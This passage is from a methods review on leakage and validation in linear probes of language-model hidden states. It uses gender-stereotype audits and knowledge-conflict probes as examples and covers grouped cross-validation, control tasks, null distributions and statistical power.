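A random split had the opposite effect on a probe that Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained to detect when a text contradicts what a model has learned. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs each question with two versions of a passage. One version supports the correct answer, and the other replaces that answer with a different name, date or similar item, so that it conflicts with the model's knowledge. The two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels.

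Yen fitted a logistic regression to 852 hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 with a split that kept both versions of each item together. If the random split put 80% of the rows in training, and the probe was right 56% of the time on test rows whose partner was not in training, then it was right about one time in six on test rows whose partner was in training. Kirin's preference probe followed the same pattern.

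At the best layer, accuracy with the corrected split was about 0.88. Yen had previously chosen layer 20 for study based on held-out accuracy with the random split. That layer averaged 0.88 over 20 corrected splits, so the leakage probably did not lead to a bad choice. Leakage could easily cause a bad choice elsewhere, because it distorts accuracy more at layers where the signal is weak.

Opposite labels do not always lower the score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They trained linear probes on the hidden states to detect whether the text contained such an error. Each problem had one clean version and two corrupted versions, and the two corrupted versions were identical except that one also asked the model how confident it was.

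Goel and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with cross-validation that kept all versions of a problem in the same fold. Across five models, the AUC was 0.991 to 0.997 with ordinary folds and 0.992 to 0.998 with grouped folds. No model's score changed by more than 0.003, and four of the five scored slightly higher with grouped folds.

Leakage probably did not affect these probes as it did Yen's because the signal they detected, like that of stated gender, was strong enough to outweigh anything they had memorised. The difference between the two versions was much harder to detect at layer 8 in Yen's experiment. The two corrupted versions in Goel and colleagues' data also shared a label, so memorising one would have helped a probe classify the other.

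Their grouped split could still put problems from the same template in both training and test data, because twelve templates generated all 500 problems. This should matter little, since every template produced both clean and corrupted versions. The kind of error could matter more, because errors occur only in corrupted text. There were five kinds, such as a result that was one too high or ten times too large. When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four kinds and tested it on the fifth, the AUC ranged from just above 0.91 to 1.0, depending on the model and the error. Some of these scores were well below the 0.99 that the probes reached when trained on every kind of error, whereas keeping the problems apart had not lowered the AUC.

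### A correction in work on looped models

Kirin reports a smaller and less certain effect in looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times. The probe had to pick the best of several candidate answers to a question. An earlier version of the paper reported 66.9% accuracy, and the current version reports 62.7%. Random choice would score about 28%.

The correction removed 195 mathematics items whose identification numbers were not unique. Kirin had built the numbers from row positions, which repeat across subjects in the source dataset, and some numbers appeared on both sides of the split. Kirin also changed how ties are scored, which lowered the score by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Removing the items accounts for the remaining drop of about 3.5 points.

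Leakage may not account for all of those 3.5 points. Removing items changes the test questions as well as the training data, and the 95% intervals around these scores extend almost four points in each direction. Questions that happen to share a number may also have little else in common. The correction illustrates how a grouped split can go wrong better than it measures the effect of leakage on accuracy.

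### Why the effects differ

The next table shows the four comparisons in which the siblings and their labels are clearest. For Tong and colleagues, it gives the neural network's results for Llama on the known questions.

| Study | What siblings share | Labels of siblings | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hai and Li, mixed dataset | Context | Opposite or unrelated | AUC 0.69 to 0.72 | At most 0.011 higher |
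| Tong and colleagues | A person | Probably often the same | AUC 0.765 | AUC 0.904 |
| Yen, layer 8 | Question and most of the passage | Opposite | Accuracy 0.56 | Accuracy 0.244 |
| Goel and colleagues | Arithmetic problem | Mixed | AUC 0.992 to 0.998 | Within 0.003 |

#### Labels and signal strength

Sibling examples in Yen's data were much more alike than two questions about the same scientist, but the random split lowered the score because the text the siblings shared pointed to the wrong label. A person's identity could help predict the label in Tong and colleagues' data, but the context in Hai and Li's data could not.

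If a probe already scores close to 1.0 on new rows, leakage can't raise the score much. Goel and colleagues' result therefore shows that their probes did not need to memorise problems, but not what would happen with the same split if the label were harder to read.

The ceiling does not explain the difference between the two classifiers that Tong and colleagues tested. On the known questions for Llama, the random split closed 59% of the gap between the grouped AUC and a perfect score for the neural network, but only 10% for the detector. The detector's logistic regression had 127 inputs and a strong penalty (C = 0.03, compared with 1 in Hai and Li's probes), which made it less able to memorise individual people.

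#### How readily the classifier copies

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) compared more methods on an ordinary text classification task, assigning product codes to purchase records from two US states. A typical record is "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". Government offices buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test rows had a matching text in the training set. For the methods that learned from word counts, accuracy was 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points higher under the random split than under a split that kept identical texts on the same side.

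The increase from leakage depended heavily on the method. For the most detailed codes in the California records, it was 8.6 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training text. It was 5.1 points for naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from individual words, and 1.3 points for a classifier that compares each text with the average of its class. A fine-tuned language model with 67 million weights gained only 3.4 points. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier gains from leakage. How readily it copies a label from a similar text is a better guide. Gupta concludes that there is no standard amount to subtract from a published score to correct for leakage.

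Yen's logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers, but it could also copy easily because each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, more than four times the number of rows.

Gupta's results also show that scoring the new rows of a random split separately cannot replace a grouped split. In the California records, naive Bayes classified 56.0% of the repeated texts correctly and 31.9% of the new ones. With the grouped split, where every test text was new, its accuracy was 40.8%. Gupta attributes the difference partly to the grouped split leaving a more varied set of texts to train on. Another likely reason is that the new texts in a random split are mostly rare purchases, while a grouped test set also contains common ones. In a bias dataset, the few occupations that a random split leaves out of training may be similarly unusual.

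#### What to expect from a stereotype probe

Tong and colleagues' scientists are a closer comparison than Hai and Li's markers for a probe that predicts stereotype labels from sentences about occupations. A model may answer some questions about a scientist correctly and others wrongly, but sentences about one occupation always share a label, so memorising that label helps the probe even more. A random split could therefore raise the AUC by more than the 0.14 to 0.22 that Tong and colleagues measured, unless the probe already does well on occupations outside its training data.

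## Which splits and checks guard against leakage?

The main safeguard against leakage is a grouped split, which keeps sibling rows together in either the training or the test data. Rows can be siblings in several ways at once, so the researcher has to decide which kind matters for the claim. Other checks can show that a probe memorises easily, or that its score could be due to chance, but they can't replace a suitable grouped split.

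### Grouped cross-validation step by step

Take again the 900 sentences that combine 45 occupations with 20 templates, each labeled with the stereotype of its occupation. To test a probe on unfamiliar occupations, a researcher can run five-fold cross-validation grouped by occupation:

1. She gives every sentence an identifier for its occupation. This identifier is the grouping key.
2. She divides the 45 occupations at random into five folds of nine, with a similar mix of female and male stereotypes in each.
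3. She trains the probe on the 720 sentences in four of the folds.
4. She scores the 180 sentences in the fifth fold, all of which are about occupations missing from the training data.
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 until every fold has been the test set once, then averages the five scores.

A random five-fold split would also train on 720 sentences and test on 180. Splitting by occupation instead lowers q, the share of test sentences whose occupation also appears in training, from 1 to 0.

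For counterfactual pairs, the smallest group that can safely be assigned to a single split is the pair itself. Larger groups, such as Hai and Li's contexts, also keep pairs together, as long as both members of a pair always belong to the same group.

Grouping also reduces the effective sample size. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people. If the claim is about new people, the sample size is 30. By the same reasoning, the 900 sentences contain only 45 independent examples of how a model represents an occupation.

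Mistakes in the grouping key can undo a grouped split, so Kirin recommends checking that no group has rows on both sides. This check can still miss copies that have different identifiers, a problem Zolfaghari (2026) encountered in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. In a control condition with two models fine-tuned on random data, where a probe should have found nothing, the AUC was close to 1.0. Zolfaghari compared the hidden states in pairs, found some that were bit-for-bit identical, and checked whether the copies were in different folds. Making each cluster of duplicates a group removed the problem.

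The same comparison would detect the identical vectors that left-to-right models produce for "The nurse" in different templates, but not two differently worded sentences about nurses.

### Choosing what to hold out

The grouping key should follow from the claim, because a split tests the probe only on whatever it holds out.

| Claim about the probe | What to hold out | What training and test data still share |
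|---|---|---|
| It detects gender stereotypes of occupations in general | Occupations | Templates |
| It does not depend on the wording | Templates | Occupations |
| It detects stated gender from unfamiliar markers | Markers | Contexts |
| It detects stereotypes of new occupations in new wording | Occupations and templates | Language and style |

Tong and colleagues grouped their questions by person because they wanted to predict errors about people the classifier had not seen. If they had held out question wordings instead, every person would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

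To hold out both occupations and templates, the researcher divides the occupations into five folds of nine and the templates into five folds of four. She then picks one fold of each to hold out. This sorts the 900 sentences into four blocks:

| | 16 training templates | 4 held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| **36 training occupations** | 576 sentences (64%), train | 144 sentences (16%), discard |
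| **9 held-out occupations** | 144 sentences (16%), discard | 36 sentences (4%), test |

When a researcher holds out one of five occupation folds and one of five template folds, she has to discard the 32% of sentences that combine a training occupation with a held-out template, or the reverse. Training on a sentence that puts a training occupation in a held-out template would expose the probe to that template, and testing on it would reward memorising the occupation. Running all 25 pairings of occupation and template folds tests every sentence once.

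The discarded blocks are useful for diagnosis as long as they stay out of training. Suppose the probe labels 98% of sentences correctly when a known occupation appears in a new template, but only 60% when a new occupation appears in a known template. Then the probe has memorised occupations, and the template's wording has little effect on its accuracy.

A two-way split also leaves less training data, 576 sentences instead of 720, which can lower the score even without leakage. To measure leakage fairly, the researcher should give the random split only 576 training sentences too.

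Cao and colleagues faced a similar problem in their study of relations between word pairs, such as "robin" and "bird". They divided the vocabulary by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so that "body" and "bodies" stayed together. They trained on pairs with both words in the training vocabulary, tested on pairs with both words in the test vocabulary, and dropped the rest. With their four folds, this would place 56% of randomly formed pairs in training and 6% in testing, and discard the other 38%. They also removed reversed copies, keeping either "day" and "night" or "night" and "day". Under these conditions, none of the three language models scored above 0.27 on any of the six relations after subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

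### Testing on a separate vocabulary

A researcher can go further and test on a different kind of word. Xiao and Li (2026) did this in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* for Spanish and French, where nouns for objects have a grammatical gender (the Spanish word for the moon, "luna", is feminine). They wanted to remove grammatical gender from the hidden states without erasing the difference between words for women and men.

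They estimated the direction of grammatical gender from about 6,000 nouns per language, none of which referred to people. Five-fold cross-validation over the nouns tested whether the direction also worked for unfamiliar ones. A separate list of 100 occupation pairs per language, such as "actor" and "actriz", served only for testing. Removing the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors reduced the gender gap among held-out nouns by 93% on average and preserved 82% of the gap between the occupation words. (One passage measures the gap along the direction that was just removed, where it would always be zero. The formal definition uses a separate direction for semantic gender.)

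No occupation was used to find the direction, so memorised occupations can't explain the 82%, but shared word endings could still contribute to it. Many feminine Spanish nouns end in "-a", as does "profesora", and Xiao and Li averaged the pieces of any word that the tokenizer had split. A direction that partly represents the ending would carry over from objects to occupations. In English, the shared ending of "waitress" and "actress" could cause the same problem.

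Some probes, like those of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, learn gender from explicit statements and then score occupations, so they are also tested on a separate vocabulary. Hai and Li ran both this kind of test and an ordinary probe for stereotype labels, and got very different results from the two.

### Hai and Li's occupation test

The 160 gender-free sentences cover 16 professions, with ten sentences for each. Nine of the professions are male-dominated and seven are female-dominated. On these sentences, the probe trained directly on stereotype labels reached an AUC of 1.000 in every model, while the marker-trained probe reached 0.688 to 0.873.

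Hai and Li say only that this test was grouped, and their usual group is one profession in one template. Grouped this way, the 160 sentences form 80 pairs, five for each profession. A profession would be new to the probe only if all five of its pairs landed in the same fold. If the pairs were assigned at random, the chance of this happening to at least one of the 16 professions was about 1.5% per round of cross-validation. On average, the probe had trained on about six other sentences about the profession it was being tested on.

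The same professions therefore almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets, so a score of 1.000 doesn't show whether the probe learned the stereotype or just the identity of each occupation. A better test would hold out one male-dominated and one female-dominated profession, train on the other 14, and check whether the probe gives the female-dominated one the higher female score. The share of the 63 such pairs that the probe orders correctly is an AUC for professions absent from its training data.

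Comparing the grouped score with the score from a random split would not have exposed the problem. Professions recur across folds in both splits, so both scores would be near 1.000. The comparison can reveal only leakage that the chosen grouping key prevents.

The marker-trained probe avoids this kind of leakage, but its scores are less certain than they look. Hai and Li report p-values of at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which the variance formula for AUC gives if all 160 sentences are independent. Under that assumption, the standard deviation is 0.046, so an AUC of 0.688 is about four standard deviations above chance.

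If the ten sentences about a profession all got nearly the same score, the effective sample size would be only 16, the number of professions. The standard deviation would rise to 0.15, so the lowest score, 0.688, would be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance, and the highest, 0.873, about 2.5. The truth probably lies between these extremes. The highest score, from Qwen2.5-7B, is fairly good evidence that the gender direction carries over to stereotypes, while the lowest is weak evidence. All six models scored above chance, but this adds less support than it seems to because they were all tested on the same 16 professions.

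### Choosing layers and preprocessing inside the folds

Nested cross-validation keeps test scores from influencing the choice of layer. It adds a second round of splitting inside each training set.

Suppose a researcher wants to choose among 12 layers and five penalty strengths, which makes 60 combinations. She sets aside the first outer fold for testing and divides the remaining rows into four inner folds. For each combination, she trains on three inner folds and scores the fourth, in rotation. She then retrains the best combination on all four and scores the outer fold once. After repeating this for every outer fold, she has five test scores that played no part in any choice. Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits as

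K_outer × (K_inner × combinations + 1)

which comes to 5 × (4 × 60 + 1) = 1,205 here. For linear probes on a few hundred sentences, that is affordable.

The inner folds need the same grouping as the outer ones. Random inner folds would favour the combinations of settings that best let the probe memorise occupations, typically those with a weak penalty. The outer scores would still be valid, but they would be scores for a badly chosen probe, and the researcher might miss a real signal.

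Nested selection yields a score for the whole procedure, which may pick a different layer in each outer fold. A curve of scores across all layers is more informative about which layer encodes gender best. Goel and colleagues chose the layer and one of two ways of pooling tokens using the same data on which they reported their score. This could have raised their AUC only slightly, because it was already above 0.99.

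Even a carefully selected layer may be wrong for another task. Yen applied probes trained on NQ-Swap to a different task. On held-out NQ-Swap rows, layer 20 was more accurate than layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82). On one comparison in the second task, layer 20 had an AUC of 0.63 and layer 28 had 0.98. Nested selection on NQ-Swap would probably have favoured layer 20, the worse layer for that comparison.

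Researchers also need to fit any preprocessing that learns from data on only the training rows of each fold, then apply it unchanged to the test rows. This alone doesn't prevent all leakage. In Tong and colleagues' random splits, the preprocessing used only training rows and no two rows were identical, but questions about the same person appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Control tasks and selectivity

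A control task measures how easily a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for probes that predict parts of speech. They gave each word one random tag, regardless of context, and matched the frequencies of the random tags to those of the real ones.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, with these results:

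| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could also learn almost any tags. Shrinking it to ten hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

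Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Similarly, a bias researcher who compares layers using training and test data that share occupations could favour layers that make occupations easy to recognise.

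#### Why a control task can't replace a grouped split

The control task is learnable only if the words in the test data also occur in training. Hewitt and Liang give its ceiling, which in the notation used for sibling rows is

highest control accuracy = q + (1 − q) × chance

For a stereotype probe, the matching control task randomly labels each occupation female or male. Under a random split of the 900 sentences, q is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. If the researcher holds out whole occupations, q is 0 and the ceiling is 50%, because the probe can still memorise the labels of its training occupations, but these don't help it predict the random labels of the others. The control task measures memorising only when the split lets memorising improve test accuracy.

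The earlier probe, which labels 98% of sentences correctly for familiar occupations and 60% for new ones, might also reach 97% on random occupation labels under the same random split. Its selectivity would then be one point, which is a clear warning but doesn't reveal the 60% accuracy on new occupations. A researcher might even conclude that the model encodes no stereotypes. With only 45 occupations and thousands of coordinates, a linear probe will have low selectivity whether or not the model encodes a stereotype, because both tasks are easy to memorise. Only the grouped split shows that the probe does somewhat better than chance on new occupations.

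A control task must assign random labels to each occupation, not to each sentence. Hai and Li trained three kinds of classifier on neutral sentences that were each labelled at random, and none of the 72 tests found a signal. This confirmed that the random labels in their main experiments added no information. It could not have shown whether the classifiers memorised occupations, because two sentences about nurses were as likely to have different labels as the same one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and omits this requirement. High selectivity means that the real labels were easier to learn than the random ones. The review treats this as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, but it could also happen if the real labels were correlated with something else.

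#### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble the tasks they are meant to match. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task memorises every word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words. This objection is weaker for stereotype labels, because a word like "nurse" has the same label in every sentence, whether the labels are real or random.

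A second objection comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task of predicting random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hidden states differ in how clearly they identify words, so control accuracy also depends on the language model.

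#### Controls for labels that vary within a group

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to groups other than words. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

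One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. In the main results, all 50 probes scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

This second control would suit probes that predict a model's own answers. A researcher could shuffle the answers among the questions about one occupation, or among the versions of one BBQ scene. If the probe does no better on the real answers than on the shuffled ones, it has learned only which occupations or scenes tend to get stereotyped answers. The control doesn't work for stereotype labels, because all sentences about an occupation have the same label, so shuffling the labels changes nothing.

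### Shuffled labels and random directions

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, while a null distribution shows what scores to expect when there is nothing to find. One way to obtain it is to shuffle the real labels, retrain the probe, score it, and repeat this many times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (number of shuffles + 1)

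The labels have to be shuffled among whole groups, which here are occupations. Suppose the researcher uses a random split and shuffles labels among individual sentences. Sentences about the same occupation will no longer share a label, so the shuffled scores will centre on 0.50 and a leaked score of 0.98 will look highly significant. If she instead shuffles labels among whole occupations, the probes trained on shuffled labels can memorise each occupation's label, just as the real probe did. Their scores will also be near 0.98, so the real score will no longer look significant.

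The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can get. Yen used 100, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. Because Yen tested 21 layers, the lowest p-value had to be below about 0.0024 to count as significant at the 5% level, which takes at least 419 shuffles. Yen therefore calls this part of the analysis uninformative.

#### Random directions

A researcher who applies a probe to a new task can also compare it with random directions, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did for their gender direction. Yen's results show why this comparison matters. Yen changed a year in each biography and asked a model to split the biographies into single claims. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The probe trained on the earlier dataset separated the two kinds of claim with an AUC of up to 0.98.

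At the last layer, the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. For groups of 108 and 62 independent rows, the usual formula predicts a 95% range of only about 0.41 to 0.59 by chance. The two kinds of claim evidently differ in many ways, so a random direction often separates them well, though either kind may score higher. Probes that Yen trained directly on these claims scored 0.98 or more at every layer, which fits this explanation.

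An AUC of 0.91 at layer 19 was therefore unremarkable, since random directions reached 0.92 there. After correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions. When Yen instead drew random directions that followed the spread of the claims' own hidden states, no layer was significant.

Hai and Li compared their marker-trained probe's AUC of 0.688 with its sampling error, but not with the AUCs of random directions. Their 16 professions are a small, structured sample like Yen's, so some random directions would probably score as high as the probe. Testing a few thousand random directions would take little computing because it requires no training.

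Random directions can't detect leakage, however. A probe that has memorised its test occupations will beat almost all of them.

### Repeated splits are not independent

Repeating cross-validation with new random splits makes the score depend less on one lucky split, but it adds no new data. Baygin and colleagues point out that repetition can't fix a split that uses the wrong unit. If every split puts the same occupations in both the training and test sets, the scores will agree closely and all be too high.

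Treating the repeats as independent also makes chance results look significant. Hai and Li measured this by running their whole procedure on random noise, where any detection is a false alarm. Their test should have raised false alarms 5% of the time. An earlier version of their analysis divided the standard deviation by √5, for the five repeats, and its false alarm rate was 22% to 32%, except in a setting they had deliberately broken by including duplicate rows, where it reached 37%.

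Most of the excess comes from dividing the standard deviation by √5. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a score 1.645 standard deviations above chance. The division lowers this threshold to 0.74 true standard deviations, which noise exceeds 23% of the time. Cross-validation adds to the excess because the probes for different folds share training rows, which increased the spread of the noise scores by 17 to 31% in the intact settings.

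Without the division by √5, the false-alarm rate was still 7–11%. Hai and Li therefore multiplied the standard deviation by 1.4, which lowered the rate to 2–4% in the intact settings. The rate remained at 12% in the setting with duplicates, so the correction doesn't protect against copies in the data. The factor of 1.4 is also specific to their procedure, and other researchers would need to run their own procedure on noise to find the right factor.

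Testing many models and kinds of bias increases the risk of a false alarm. In sets of 24 tests on noise, the uncorrected method produced at least one false alarm 83 to 95% of the time. Applying the factor of 1.4 and dividing the 5% threshold by 24 reduced this to 3% or less.

### A reporting checklist

- State the claim, the unit held out to test it, and the number of such units in each class. "Nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated occupations" is more informative than "160 sentences".
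- Count the groups and the identical hidden states that occur on both sides of the split. Both counts should be zero.
- Give the random and the grouped score, and the gap between them, using the same layer, settings and number of training rows. A gap near zero is reassuring only if the key matches the claim and the grouped score leaves room for an increase. Siblings with matching and opposite labels can also cancel each other out.
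- Explain how the layer, penalty and preprocessing were chosen and which rows influenced them, and show the scores for all layers.
- Report a control task with one random label per group, scored under the random split, where memorising can raise the score.
- For shuffled labels or random directions, give the number of draws, the unit shuffled or the way the directions were drawn, and the correction for multiple tests.
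- Say whether the error bars describe new divisions of the same data or an estimate for new occupations.

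## Why can a probe's score mislead even when the split is clean?

A grouped split prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising rows related to the test rows. The score still depends on which texts the researcher chose, how many there are and how often each label occurs. Hai and Li give the example of an auditor who probes one model for gender three times. The AUC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on ordinary text, where about seven sentences in ten mention no gender. It falls to 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions, and she can't distinguish that last score from guessing.

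### Explicit markers make the task trivial

In Hai and Li's experiments, probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias when every sentence stated the group. A program that searched the text for the 16 gender markers would also score 1.000, without any language model. The probe's success therefore shows only that the model represents these words differently, which it must do to process them.

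A score of 1.000 also cannot rank models, because the AUC barely changes once the classes are far apart. Even at the smallest distance between classes, s = 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe would misorder only about 2.5 in every billion pairs of one female and one male sentence. The 680 test sentences form 115,600 such pairs, so no test set of realistic size would distinguish this model from one with a much larger s.

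Hai and Li advise researchers to compare the class separation, s, itself, but s is easy to overestimate. The obvious method computes s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ from the difference between the class means, Δ, and the variation within each class, Σ. This squares any chance error in Δ, and the squared error always adds to the result. On 300 rows of pure noise with 768 numbers each, the method estimated s at 3.24 when the true value was 0. A real separation of that size would allow an AUC of 0.99.

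Their own estimate splits the rows into halves A and B and uses a mean difference from each:

ŝ² = Δ_Aᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ Δ_B

The chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their products tend to cancel. This method gave an average of 0.50 over four random splits of the same noise.

Even a well-measured s describes only how distinct the markers are. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest s for gender of the six models, yet its marker-trained probe was the best at distinguishing female-dominated from male-dominated occupations, so a ranking by s would put the model with the clearest sign of a stereotype last. Comparing stereotypes requires scores on sentences that state no gender.

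### Sentences without markers dilute the score

When only some sentences contain a marker, the best possible AUC is much lower. Hai and Li derive it as

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of sentences with a marker, while s and Φ are again the distance between the two marked classes and the cumulative normal function. The law follows from the definition of AUC. Draw one row from each class and ask how often the probe puts them in the right order. The answer depends on how many of the two rows contain a marker:

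| Rows with a marker | How often | Chance of the right order | α = 0.3, large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α² | Φ(s/√2) | 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 |
| One | 2α(1 − α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) | 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 |
| Neither | (1 − α)² | 1/2 | 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 |

The last column adds up to 0.755, the limit for the mixed dataset. The distance is halved when only one row contains a marker, because the law places neutral sentences midway between the two classes. (This held roughly for 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were religion in two sizes of GPT-2, where the law predicted the scores just as well.)

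The measured AUC at α = 0.3 was between 0.67 and 0.73. It was lower than the law predicts, probably because the law describes an ideal probe, while a real one has to find the right direction from fewer than 90 marked sentences. A reader who sees 0.73 without knowing α might think the model encodes the attribute weakly, even though the score could hardly have been higher.

Very different situations can produce the same AUC. An ideal probe scores 0.70 if 23% of the texts contain an unmistakable marker and the rest contain no signal, or if every text carries a faint signal with s = 0.74. The AUC alone therefore doesn't distinguish a corpus that seldom mentions gender from a model that barely represents it.

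Hai and Li measured s once for each combination, on fully marked sentences, and used the law to predict the AUC at nine values of α. The typical error was 0.015 and the largest 0.048. The close fit is good evidence for the dilution effect but weak evidence about the models. Once s exceeds 6.6, the law is within 0.005 of ½ + α(2 − α)/2, which doesn't contain s, so any model that clearly distinguishes the markers would produce nearly the same curve.

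A more powerful classifier can't raise the ceiling, because nothing in a neutral sentence helps to predict a random label. The remedy is to count the marked texts, report α beside the AUC, and compare the score with the ceiling for that α. Researchers who can recognise the markers can also report the AUC for marked and unmarked texts separately.

#### When neutral text is informative

The law assumes that neutral sentences carry no information about the label. Hai and Li ensured this by labeling them at random. The assumption often fails in real text, since a biography that never mentions gender may still mention nursing, which correlates with gender.

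To see what happens then, they took gender-free sentences about 16 occupations and let some of the labels follow the stereotype. When half of the labels matched it, which is the same as labeling at random, the AUC fell towards 0.5 as marked sentences became rarer. When three quarters matched, it stopped falling at a floor of 0.64 to 0.69. It also no longer rose steadily with α, as the law requires, but dipped by up to 0.081. When all the labels matched, the AUC stayed near 1 whatever the share of marked sentences. (The paper's appendix describes the labeling slightly differently, but only this reading makes 50% equivalent to random labels.)

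A probe that predicted every label from the occupation's stereotype could reach about 0.75 when three quarters of the labels match, so the floor is close to that limit. But the probe could have memorised which label usually went with each occupation, so on natural text such a floor may reflect a correlation in the dataset rather than a stereotype in the model. Hai and Li recommend applying the law to natural text only if the neutral sentences are also tested separately, with a probe trained on markers alone.

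### A small sample can hide a real signal

A score near 0.5 may mean that the hidden states contain no linear signal, or that the test had little chance of detecting one. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect, and Hai and Li argue that a bias audit needs a power calculation before anyone interprets a negative result.

With n test rows split evenly between two classes, the standard deviation of the AUC under pure chance is about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 rows. A one-sided test at the 5% level then requires an AUC above 0.555. If a small share α of the texts contain an unmistakable marker, the best possible AUC exceeds 0.5 by roughly α. At 300 rows, it therefore reaches the threshold only when 5 to 6% of the texts, about 16 sentences, contain a marker, however distinct the markers are. Even then, an ideal probe passes the test only half the time.

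Hai and Li's results include many such misses. All 24 combinations clearly represented the markers, yet the probe's score was significant in only 162 of 216 datasets of 300 sentences with varying shares of marked text. Reading the other 54 as evidence of an unbiased model would contradict the same models' perfect scores.

The number of test rows needed for a given power is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 (AUC − ½)²)

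where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% test, z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, and the AUC is the one the law predicts. For unmistakable markers this gives:

| Texts with a marker | Best possible AUC | Rows, single test set | Rows, pooled cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.520 | 5,300 | 10,300 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 450 |
| 20% | 0.680 | 64 | 125 |

The last column is about twice as large because Hai and Li widen the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 for cross-validated scores. All of these figures are minimums, since a trained probe performs worse than the ideal one. In simulations where s was known, marked texts had to make up 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share for detection to succeed half the time.

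More data also reduces overfitting, though slowly. Doubling the number of sentences narrowed the gap between training and held-out AUC by 4 to 8% with the usual penalty, and by 18 to 23% with a penalty a hundred times stronger.

Stereotypes are harder to detect than markers because the signal is weaker and there are fewer independent examples. Suppose the true AUC for telling female-dominated from male-dominated occupations is 0.69, close to the lowest value in Hai and Li's test of their marker-trained probes. The formula then gives 57 rows, but sentences about the same occupation are not independent. If only the 16 occupations in that test count as independent examples, 80% power requires a true AUC of about 0.86. A researcher with 16 occupations could therefore easily miss a moderate stereotype, even with thousands of sentences.

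Hai and Li turn this into a procedure. The auditor measures α in her texts, decides on the smallest s that would matter, and calculates how many rows she needs. If she has fewer, she reports that the audit is underpowered, or adds marked texts and recalculates. If she has enough and the probe detects no signal, she can report that the hidden states contain no linear signal of at least that size. However, adding too many marked texts brings back the uninformative score of 1.000.

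### The probe may learn the topic

In real text, gender and topic often go together, so a probe can predict gender by recognising, say, the occupation. Keeping related rows on the same side of the split doesn't solve this, because the training and test data have the same imbalance.

Hai and Li created a confound of this kind on purpose. They resampled the training sentences so that the gender label correlated with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personal trait, then tested the probe on sentences where the two were unrelated. The AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation in training to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. The probe had evidently relied partly on topic, which didn't predict the gender label in the test sentences.

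The paper calls the intermediate points noisy because each comes from a single resampling. At a correlation of 0.2, the AUC was higher than with no correlation. The paper therefore claims only an overall penalty, not a steady fall in AUC as the correlation grows. The two end points also come from single draws, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

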